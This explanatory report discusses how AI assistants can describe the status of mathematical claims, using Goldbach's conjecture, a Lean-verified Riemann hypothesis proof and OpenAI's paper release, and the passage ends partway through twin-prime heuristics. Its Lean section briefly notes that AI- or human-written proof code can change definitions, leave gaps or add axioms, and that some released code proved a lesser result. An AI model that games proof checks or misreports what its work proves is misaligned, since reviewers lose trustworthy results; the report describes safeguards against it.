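# How AI assistants should state the epistemic status of open, conjectural and independent claims

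## What is the epistemic status of a claim?

The epistemic status of a claim is how well established it is at a given date, and by what kind of support. "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" and "there is life elsewhere in the galaxy" have the same grammatical form, but people have measured boiling points for centuries, while nobody has yet observed life beyond Earth. Speakers mark the difference with words such as "it is well established that" or "probably". AI assistants have to choose such words too, sometimes for claims whose status has recently changed. This report begins with mathematics because mathematicians have an unusually definite idea of what establishes a claim.

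### One question, four answers

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "Is every even number above 2 a sum of two primes?" A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Small cases are easy to check. For example, 8 is 3 + 5, and the blog Explaining Science (2019) lists six ways to split 100, from 3 + 97 to 47 + 53. The statement is called Goldbach's conjecture, after the Prussian mathematician Christian Goldbach, who raised it in a letter to Leonhard Euler on 7 June 1742. On 19 September 2026, Llorente-Saguer wrote in *A Lock-Free, GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* that it "remains unproven". The record computer check reached 4 × 10¹⁸, or four million trillion, and found no exception.

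If an assistant simply answers "yes", it may well be correct, but a listener will assume that somebody has proved the claim, and checking finitely many cases cannot prove it. The logarithmic integral, for example, is a standard formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number. The estimate is never too low up to 10¹⁹, according to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page, but mathematicians have proved that it becomes too low near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

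"I'm not sure" honestly describes the speaker's uncertainty, but it doesn't tell the listener whether there is an answer to look up. A student who had forgotten a textbook answer would use the same words.

"Nobody knows" is a better answer, as long as it is up to date. It gives the claim's status but leaves out the evidence. The same answer also applies to whether the digit of pi in position 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is even, where there is no reason to lean one way.

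A fuller answer could run: "Nobody had proved or disproved this as of early December 2026. Computers have found no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and many mathematicians believe it is true." A reader can check each part separately. An automated checking tool, proof-engine (2026), produced something close to this on 28 March 2026. It tested every even number up to 1,000,000 by two methods, found no counterexample, and cited the larger record. Its stated reason for not answering "proved" was that a finite range cannot settle a claim about infinitely many numbers. Its one-word verdict, "UNDETERMINED", is the weakest part, since a reader could take it to mean that nobody can ever determine the answer.

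An *axiom* is a statement that mathematicians adopt as a starting point without proving it. A *proof* is an argument that derives a statement from axioms by steps of logic, and a statement counts as proved once people or programs have checked the argument and found it correct. A *conjecture* is a precise statement that someone proposes as probably true without a proof. In *What if they are all wrong?*, Pak (2020) described the world's conjectures as "a lot of beliefs about unproven claims". A problem is *open* at a given date if, as far as is publicly known, nobody has proved the statement, disproved it, or shown that it can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms.

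*Heuristic evidence* is support short of proof, such as numerical checks, probabilistic models and analogies. There is plenty of it for Goldbach's conjecture. The student magazine De Econometrist (2026) gives two reasons why many mathematicians believe the conjecture: computer checks, and a probability argument based on how common primes are near a large number. Roughly, larger even numbers can be written as a sum of two numbers in more ways, so there are more chances that both numbers in one of those sums are prime.

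### Truth, establishment, expert belief and confidence

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens a statement, such as "probably" or "it is believed that". In "Goldbach's conjecture is probably true", the hedge could mean that the evidence is strong, that most experts lean towards it, or that the speaker half remembers reading about it. Even careful writers can misstate a claim's status. The University of St Andrews' *Although I Cannot Prove it…* states that the conjecture "holds, but could never be formally proven". The absence of a known counterexample doesn't show that the conjecture is true, and the lack of a proof so far doesn't show that one is impossible.

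Linguists partly solve this problem by separating evidence, the source of a speaker's information, from commitment, the speaker's degree of certainty. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) use this distinction in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, where they tested whether eight language models from 2024 could choose words to match. In one kind of story, a toy is in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy "must" be in the third, and if it rules out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others. The best model chose correctly 95.3% of the time and the worst 51.2%, which is about chance. The models did worse when the right word was "may".

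An assistant needs to distinguish four things about a claim: whether it is true, whether anyone has established it, what experts believe about it, and how confident the speaker is. Any two of these can diverge. For example, a claim can be true even though nobody has established it.

A claim can be true before anyone has proved it. Mathematicians have long asked how many colours it takes to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) recounts that for nearly 70 years they knew only that the answer lay between 4 and 7. Aubrey de Grey ruled out 4 in 2018, and in 2026 a proof from the AI company OpenAI ruled out 5. Five colours were already too few in 1950, decades before that proof. Experts can also believe a claim that is false. The formula that fails near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ had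 looked like a reliable overestimate to mathematicians who worked from tables of primes.

Nearly everyone can also believe a claim that has not been established. Until November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about how the primes are distributed, was one that "everyone believed was true, yet nobody could prove" (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

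Of the four, the speaker's confidence is the most loosely tied to the others. Harald Helfgott proved in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes. If a model gives this theorem a 70% chance of being true, the figure reflects the model's own uncertainty, and the theorem is still proved. Confidence can also exceed proof. Euler replied to Goldbach that the two-prime statement was one "I regard as a completely certain theorem, although I cannot prove it" (quoted in Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh, 2026, *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture*). Confidence can differ from expert opinion too. Under the post at Explaining Science, one reader called a paper on the conjecture a "clean proof", against the view of nearly everyone in the field, but withdrew the praise after rereading the paper.

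Finally, an assistant can be certain that a problem is open and be wrong. The Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles, was open at the start of 2026 but was proved about seven months later. A model trained on text from before the proof could be completely certain that the problem is still open. An assistant can also be sure that a problem is open while being quite unsure of its answer. One example is P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Lance Fortnow ranked it as the biggest open problem in mathematics in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026).

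*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. About seven in ten of the claims that a well-calibrated speaker puts at 70% are true. Because calibration is a property of many statements taken together, a perfectly calibrated model can still put Helfgott's theorem at 70%. Good calibration therefore doesn't guarantee good reports about status.

An assistant cannot infer a problem's status from its own uncertainty alone. A model may be unsure of its next word because it lacks a fact, or because many wordings would do equally well. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) used small classifiers on a model's internal states to predict, fairly well, where a much larger model would be more confident. This helps to find facts that a small model lacks and a larger one has, but no text contains the missing fact for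 an open problem.

### A date, a community and a set of axioms

On 19 May 2026 the mathematician Alex Kontorovich described the status of the Riemann hypothesis as "nothing is happening, and I don't really expect anything to happen" (Howlett, 2026, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*). That was a fair summary at the time, but the proof came six months later. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, admits to a similar surprise over the Unique Games Conjecture, after expecting in January that it would stay open for another 10 to 20 years.

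Language models are poorly suited to tracking such changes. A developer trains a model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, then trains it further on example answers and ratings so that it behaves as an assistant. The *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. A model with a cutoff in June 2026 could have learned from Howlett's article but not about the proof. A later cutoff may not fully solve this, because more than a century of writing treats the Riemann hypothesis as unproved and only a few weeks of writing treats it as a theorem.

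Searching the web helps, but search results need to be read with the same care. The title of Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh's paper, dated 6 November 2026, announces a proof of Goldbach's conjecture. However, the paper's central step treats approximate equalities as exact, and nothing suggests that other mathematicians have accepted the proof. In their introduction, they call the conjecture "still open" and complain about the many unverified proofs in circulation. Curated lists are safer, but still limited. The 6 October edition of ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) labels 238 problems open, 243 open with some cases solved, 11 open with a disputed claim, and 6 as having a claimed resolution under review. However, only 148 of the 500 entries have a separately dated status note.

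Status also depends on whose standards apply. On 20 November 2026, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a result on fluid flow with a proof that people can read. The least digested was the proof covering the Riemann hypothesis, which existed only in Lean, a formal language in which a program can verify every step. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) gives the principles behind the institute's million-dollar prizes as correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". The hypothesis is therefore proved, but the mathematical community does not yet understand how.

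In mathematics, a claim's status also depends on the axioms. A statement is *independent* of a named set of axioms if those axioms, assuming they are consistent, can neither prove nor refute it. *Why some mathematical theorems will always be unprovable* (Bischoff, 2026) explains how the logician Kurt Gödel showed that there will always be such statements. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms, called ZFC (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), leave it undecided, while some stronger systems prove it and others refute it. Nobody has shown that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of the usual axioms, so the right word for it is "open" rather than "undecidable".

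All of this assumes that the claim is stated exactly. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately introduced one flaw when writing Goldbach's conjecture in Lean. Instead of requiring two primes to add up to the even number, the flawed version required their sum minus that number to be zero, using a subtraction that gives zero whenever the result would be negative. The pair 3 and 3 therefore passed as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. Lean checked the proof correctly and accepted it, but it was a proof of a different statement.

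The table gives one sentence for each status, accurate as of early December 2026. A *conditional result*, in the seventh row, is a theorem whose proof assumes an unproved statement.

| Status | Example | An accurate sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | Sums of three primes | "Every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes; Harald Helfgott proved this in 2013." |
| Proved by machine-checked proof, not yet widely understood | Riemann hypothesis | "It has had a machine-checked proof since November 2026, which mathematicians are still working to understand." |
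| Disproved | The logarithmic integral never underestimates the number of primes | "This is false: it fails near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, although it holds up to 10¹⁹." |
| Open, with strong heuristic evidence | Goldbach's conjecture | "Nobody has proved or disproved it; there is no exception up to 4 × 10¹⁸, and many mathematicians believe it." |
| Open | P versus NP | "As of 3 December 2026, nobody has proved that P equals NP or that it does not." |
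| Partly settled | Colours needed for the plane | "The answer is 6 or 7; a proof in 2026 ruled out 5." |
| Conditional | Finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network | "If P differs from NP, no fast method can do this for every network." |
| Independent | Continuum hypothesis | "If ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute this." |
| Proof announced, not accepted | Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh's paper | "Two authors posted a claimed proof of Goldbach's conjecture in November 2026; the conjecture is still open." |

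### The cost of saying too much or too little

In September 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), whose headline announced a major breakthrough on Goldbach's conjecture by OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The result was real, and Lean had verified the proof, but it concerned the weaker statement that every even number above 2 is a sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition. Primes qualify, with one factor each, but so do 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3). In 2024 Alexander Mangerel had shown this for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The new proof removed both restrictions but did not settle Goldbach's conjecture.

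An assistant that repeated the headline would mislead people in ways that are hard to undo. A mathematician who took Goldbach's conjecture as proved and used it in an argument would present a conditional result as a theorem. Someone with an idea for finding a counterexample might drop it. The error also spreads, since other people will build on the theorem without checking its assumptions.

Understatement does harm that is harder to notice. Yates notes that hundreds of theorems assumed the Riemann hypothesis, so an assistant that still calls the hypothesis unproved makes all of them seem more doubtful than they now are. A researcher might spend months on a question that somebody settled in October. Heavy hedging is still tempting, because a speaker who never commits to anything is never plainly wrong. But an assistant that answers "I'm not sure" about both Helfgott's theorem and Goldbach's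 conjecture doesn't tell a student which of them can be used in a proof.

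## When can an assistant say that a statement is proved?

On Friday 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of code in the formal language Lean, with no accompanying paper. The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. By Saturday afternoon, the people who maintain Lean had certified that Alpöge's code proves the Riemann hypothesis, and readers had reported problems in Masullo's draft. An assistant answering questions that weekend needed to describe the status of each proof separately and update both descriptions on Saturday.

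### From announcement to understanding

An assistant that has only an announcement to go on can say who announced what and when, but not that the statement is proved. Alpöge himself hedged, writing "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof".

Once the full argument is public, other people can look for mistakes, and an assistant can report what they find. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the mathematician Brian Conrad had studied Masullo's draft for months and that it was "so far looking good". About eight hours later, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in the draft. Authors can sometimes repair such problems, so an assistant could accurately say that readers had reported problems, but saying that the proof was wrong would go beyond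 what anyone had shown.

An assistant can normally say that a statement is proved, and name the author and year, if a journal has accepted the paper containing the proof, because one or more experts have usually read the paper and recommended publication. But referees do miss errors, and some proofs are too difficult for them to check fully. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and many others then wrote a formal version for a computer to check, which took about 20 work-years according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

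An assistant can say that a statement is proved if the proof has been machine-checked, even if no referee has read it, as long as the formal statement correctly expresses the claim and the checking program is sound. The theorem is no less certain if nobody understands the proof well enough to explain why it works and use its ideas elsewhere, but an assistant shouldn't make up an explanation that no mathematician can yet give.

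These stages need not come in order. The Riemann hypothesis had a machine-checked proof before anyone had written a readable one. Experts had studied Masullo's draft for months, but it had no machine check.

### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a post on the blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), explaining how to read the phrase "checked in Lean". He advises asking whether the statement written in Lean means the same as the theorem in words, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid rather than exploiting a bug in Lean. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to all four questions for the Riemann hypothesis in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

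A program can check a proof, but it cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives the example of a short Lean version of Fermat's last theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The Lean version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake does little harm, since a false statement has no valid proof. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous, like the flawed version of Goldbach's conjecture described earlier.

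Such slips are hard to spot when the definitions are long. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the exceptional cases. The Riemann hypothesis is much easier to state. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs and is closely related to the primes. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained this statement, and experts had vetted it.

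To compile the code, Lean must process every file, which can take a very large computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's last theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He said he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled Alpöge's 175,187 files without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. By the next day dozens of people had done the same.

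Lean code can compile without proving the intended theorem. Its author, human or AI, might have changed a definition, left a gap with Lean's keyword "sorry", or added the conclusion as an extra axiom. A tool called Comparator guards against this. According to its entry on Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean packages, the user supplies a list of permitted axioms and a "challenge" file that states the theorem without proving it. Comparator then tests whether the "solution" proves exactly that theorem using only those axioms. Checks with Comparator and a second tool confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's own statement, and Sutherland found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

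That leaves the possibility of a bug in Lean's *kernel*, the part of the program that makes the final check of each step. To guard against this, the testers exported the proof as plain data and ran several checkers on it, written in different programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming set theory is sound. Such a test would be easy to misreport. According to Sutherland's log, older versions of both checkers "declined" the file because they didn't support one construction in it, which is not the same as rejecting the proof. A newer version of con-leche accepted the file.

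The communities' certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, but Alpöge's code proves five theorems, including the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of all five at the University of Waterloo finished on 21 November with no errors.

### How reliable is Lean?

Lean could fail because of its logic or its software, and Hales discusses the logic. Most mathematicians learn set theory, while Lean uses type theory, in which a paradoxical object such as "the set of all sets that do not contain themselves" is a syntax error. Hales cites a 1997 paper in which B. Werner showed how to translate ZFC into the kind of type theory that Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that type theory back into ZFC with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would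 therefore produce a contradiction in a set theory somewhat stronger than ZFC, which logicians have studied for decades.

Proof-checking software has recently accepted an invalid proof. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd numbers and adding one, you always reach 1. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel skipped a check on one kind of unused parameter, and the disproof contained an invalid expression there. Anyone could have used the same bug to "prove" any statement. An independent checker, nanoda, does check that parameter, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that let the expression through. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after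 receiving a report of the bug.

Paulson (2026), who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, was sceptical about the value of a second checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the second checker, nanoda, had caught all of them. Paulson's point partly stands, because those mistakes turned up in a deliberate search and not in somebody's theorem. But they show that Lean's kernel and nanoda don't share all their flaws.

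In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another bug, which affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Sutherland compiled Alpöge's code for the Riemann hypothesis with version 4.33.1, so a successful compile could not by itself rule out a proof that exploited the bug. The other checkers make that very unlikely, especially con-leche, which has its own proof of correctness. An assistant that explains why the hypothesis counts as proved should therefore mention the independent checks as well as Lean.

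### OpenAI's 722 papers

Buzzard wrote his four questions partly in response to OpenAI's release of 722 papers on 6 October 2026. The papers present results from an unreleased model, and OpenAI announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include the proof, mentioned earlier, that five colours are not enough for the plane. By Buzzard's count, about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code.

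Buzzard found that for around 38 (13%) of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suspected the same of the code for another paper, on the homotopy hypothesis.

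OpenAI has retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts problems instead of papers. Of 372 problems, 42% had a complete Lean proof, and by 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. OpenAI warns in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". No single description fits the whole release, so an assistant needs to find the particular paper, check whether it has Lean code, and read the statement in the code. As of 12 November, many of the papers had not undergone all the remaining tests, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

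A paper and its Lean code can also contain different arguments. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's September result that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" in finite time. The paper finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. It also argues that no general method can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, so an AI translation into Lean may not show whether the original argument is correct.

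This is a good reason not to call the written argument verified, but if the formal statement is right and the Lean proof is valid, the theorem holds even if the accompanying paper is full of mistakes. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) had little doubt that OpenAI's solution was correct, though they found the written proof "mostly incomprehensible". An assistant could say, "The theorem has a Lean proof, but the published paper gives a different argument."

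### Proved, but not yet understood

Alpöge avoided any mismatch by releasing no written proof. One version had run to more than 250,000 pages, which he considered unreadable. He also admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument and that Claude was the expert on parts of it.

Others are working on an explanation. Rubinstein, with the help of several AI models, has written a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function. The version of 22 November reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements and does not fully prove any of them. The Lean proof has no such gaps, so the hypothesis does not depend on thirteen unproved assumptions, although someone who read only the guide might conclude that it does.

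On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. The shorter proof should be easier to study, but it still does not explain the result.

An assistant should report the proof and the lack of understanding separately. The sentence "The Riemann hypothesis appears to be proved" expresses a lack of understanding as doubt about the result.

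### Which conditional theorems are now unconditional?

Many theorems begin with "assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis". Mathematicians use that name for more than one statement, so a proof of one of them may not be enough to prove all of those theorems.

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to nearly all complex numbers s. A *Dirichlet L-function* is a similar sum whose coefficients follow a repeating pattern, called a Dirichlet character. One example is 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …, which helps to compare primes that are one more than a multiple of 4 with those that are one less. A *Dedekind zeta function* belongs to a *number field*, a number system made by adding numbers that solve polynomial equations, such as √2, to the fractions.

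*Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) orders three conjectures from least to most general. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, the generalised hypothesis concerns Dirichlet L-functions, and the extended hypothesis concerns the Dedekind zeta functions of all number fields. Sutherland notes that "GRH" in Alpöge's release refers only to Dirichlet L-functions. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pengowray states the theorem in plain language: every zero of a Dirichlet L-function with real part strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½. The extended hypothesis was still unproved on 1 December 2026, though Alpöge expects the method to reach it "with more time".

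Miller's primality test, which Gary Miller published in 1976, is a case where the release is enough. To test an odd number n, write n − 1 as a power of 2 times an odd number d. Then choose a base a, find the remainder of aᵈ on division by n, and keep squaring. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders before the exponent reaches n − 1 is equal to n − 1. Take n = 91. Here n − 1 is 2 × 45, and 2⁴⁵ leaves remainder 57, which is neither 1 nor 90, so 91 is not prime. (It is 7 × 13.)

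Miller's test fails to detect some composite numbers with some bases, so it needs a guarantee that a small base will work. For a given composite n, all the bases that fail lie in a set on which some Dirichlet character equals 1, but that character does not equal 1 on every number that shares no prime factor with n. If the character's L-function obeys the generalised hypothesis, some small number must lie outside the set. Eric Bach showed in 1990 that there is one below 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For a number of about 100 digits, that means trying bases up to roughly 106,000. The argument uses only Dirichlet L-functions, so Miller's test has had an unconditional guarantee since November 2026. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena had already found a different fast test with no unproved assumptions in 2002.

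The release is not enough for Hooley's theorem, which concerns Emil Artin's conjecture about the remainders left when powers of a number are divided by a prime. When divided by 11, the powers of 2 leave the remainders 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1, which is every possible remainder except 0. When divided by 7, they leave only 2, 4 and 1. Artin's conjecture implies that, for every whole number other than −1 and the perfect squares, there are infinitely many primes for which its powers leave every remainder except 0. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved the conjecture on the assumption that the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number fields obey the Riemann hypothesis. For the number 2, one of these fields contains all three complex cube roots of 2. Alpöge's theorem does not cover that field's Dedekind zeta function, because it is not a product of Dirichlet L-functions.

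A later paper, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 29 November 2026), proves the extended hypothesis for totally real fields and a related class called CM fields, but the field with the cube roots of 2 belongs to neither class. The Lean check is conditional because it covers only the deduction of the theorem from three published results that Axiom did not formalise.

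For number fields in general, mathematicians have weaker results. The extended hypothesis says that a Dedekind zeta function has no zeros with real part above 0.5. *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) ruled out zeros with real part above 1 − 1/6000 for every number field. Eight days later, *Zero-free half-planes for Hecke L-functions…* (Liu, 2026) lowered the bound to about 0.8749. This large improvement still falls short of the full hypothesis, which Hooley's argument assumes.

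Hooley's theorem is therefore still conditional. This doesn't settle the status of Artin's conjecture, because someone could prove it another way. Thorner builds on recent work on the conjecture, and an assistant should check that work before calling the conjecture open or proved.

An assistant that relied on names alone could get both theorems wrong. Miller called his assumption the "Extended Riemann Hypothesis", which is Cook's term for the unproved statement, but Miller meant the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Writers often say that Hooley assumed "GRH", which sounds like the statement Alpöge proved, but Hooley needed the hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions. The safe method is to check which functions a theorem's proof uses and compare them with the functions in the new result.

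### What to say at each stage

The correct answer about the status of the Riemann hypothesis changed within hours on 20 November. Until someone compiled the code, there was only an announcement. By 21:19 UTC, two independent checkers had accepted the full proof, and one had confirmed that it proved the right statements. An assistant could then say that the proof was very probably correct, but had to add that other checks were still running, as they were when Sutherland updated the log at 22:05. After the communities published their certificate at 13:55 on 21 November, an assistant could say "proved" without qualification. While a claim's status is changing this fast, an answer should give the time as well as the date.

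| Stage | Example | Accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Riemann hypothesis, 20 November, before 16:43 UTC | "Levent Alpöge announced a proof today, written in Lean. I have not found an independent check yet." |
| Checks under way | Riemann hypothesis, 20 November, 22:05 UTC | "The code compiles and two independent checkers accept it. Other checks are still running." |
| Machine-checked | Riemann hypothesis, from 21 November, 13:55 | "The Riemann hypothesis is proved. Several independent programs have checked the proof." |
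| Proved, not yet understood | Riemann hypothesis, early December | "It is proved. Mathematicians are still working out how the argument works." |
| Posted, with reported problems | Masullo's draft | "Alessandro Masullo's draft appeared on 20 November 2026. Readers reported problems in it the same day." |
| Posted, with Lean code for a lesser result | Lech's multiplicity conjecture | "OpenAI posted a proof in October 2026. As of 12 November, its Lean code covered a corollary and not the conjecture." |
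| Posted, without Lean code | Many of OpenAI's papers | "OpenAI posted a proof in October 2026. It has no Lean code, and I have not found an independent check." |
| Refereed, then machine-checked | Kepler conjecture | "Thomas Hales proved this. Referees were 99% certain of the proof, and a computer later checked a formal version." |
| Conditional, assumption now proved | Miller's primality test | "This test is fast and always correct. The guarantee relies on a hypothesis that was proved in November 2026." |
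| Conditional, assumption still unproved | Hooley's theorem | "Hooley showed that Artin's conjecture follows from the Riemann hypothesis for certain Dedekind zeta functions. As of 1 December 2026, that assumption was not fully proved." |

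## How strong is heuristic evidence for a conjecture?

Mathematicians have assumed the Riemann hypothesis in hundreds of theorems, though it is still unproved, because the evidence for it is good. Such evidence comes in several kinds, and each has misled people in a different way. If an assistant says only "there is strong evidence", the reader doesn't have enough information to judge it.

Much of this section uses the twin prime conjecture as an example. It states that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The conjecture was still open in early September 2026.

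### Checks, weaker theorems, analogies and consequences

The simplest evidence is a finite check. Every even number that a computer tests for Goldbach's conjecture could have been an exception, so each success is slight evidence for the conjecture. But no finite search could refute the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, so the useful test there is to count the pairs up to some limit and compare the total with a prediction.

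A proof of a weaker statement is also evidence for a conjecture. *On the Twin Prime Conjecture* (Maynard, 2019) describes two such proofs for twin primes. Chen's theorem says that for infinitely many primes p, the number p + 2 has at most two prime factors. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million, and other mathematicians soon lowered this bound to 246, where it stayed for 12 years. According to 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026), Julia Stadlmann of Oxford lowered it to 240 on 31 August 2026, the company Axiom reached 212 on 3 September, and OpenAI reached 186 a few hours later.

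The standard tools, known as sieve methods, struggle to tell numbers with an even number of prime factors from numbers with an odd number. Maynard expects that a proof of the full conjecture will have to overcome this problem. The work on small gaps gets round it, so these records don't necessarily mean that a proof for gaps of 2 is near. Zhang's theorem does rule out one way the conjecture could have failed, which is that the gaps between primes eventually all grow beyond any limit.

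Evidence can also come from a similar problem that somebody has solved. Polynomials factorise much as whole numbers do, and those that cannot be factorised correspond to primes. In the 1940s André Weil proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a setting of this kind, where the coefficients come from a finite number system. His proof is good evidence for the original hypothesis, which is still unproved. But reasoning that seems sound for whole numbers can fail for polynomials. Mathematicians expect n² + 1 to be prime infinitely often because nothing obvious forces its values to factorise. The same reasoning gives the wrong answer for g⁸ + u³, where g is a polynomial in u and all coefficients are 0 or 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. This expression factorises for every choice of g, although nothing obvious forces it to.

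Finally, a conjecture gains support when one of its consequences turns out to be true. In 1997 four mathematicians deduced from the generalised Riemann hypothesis that every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes, and Helfgott later proved this without the hypothesis. This is weak evidence, since false statements can have true consequences. For example, the Mertens conjecture, described below, is false, but it implies the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved but widely believed to be true.

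### Predicting the number of twin primes

The best evidence for the twin prime conjecture comes from a probabilistic model that treats the primes as if they were randomly distributed. A number is either prime or not, so the probabilities are a device for making estimates. They are based on the prime number theorem, which implies that about one in every ln n numbers near n is prime. Near one million, ln n is about 13.8, so roughly one number in 14 is prime.

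If whether n is prime has no bearing on whether n + 2 is prime, both are prime with probability 1/(ln n)². Integrating this probability from 2 to one million gives an estimate of about 6,247 pairs.

The two events do affect each other, however, and Soundararajan, in *Small gaps between prime numbers*, shows how to correct for this one small prime at a time:

- **Divisibility by 2.** Two unrelated numbers are both odd with probability 1/4. But n and n + 2 are both odd whenever n is, which has probability 1/2. The estimate must therefore double.
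- **Divisibility by 3.** Two unrelated numbers both avoid multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. For n and n + 2 the probability is only 1/3, because n must leave remainder 2. The correction is 1/3 ÷ 4/9 = 3/4.
- **Divisibility by a larger prime p.** The same argument gives (1 − 2/p) ÷ (1 − 1/p)², which is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and gets closer and closer to 1.

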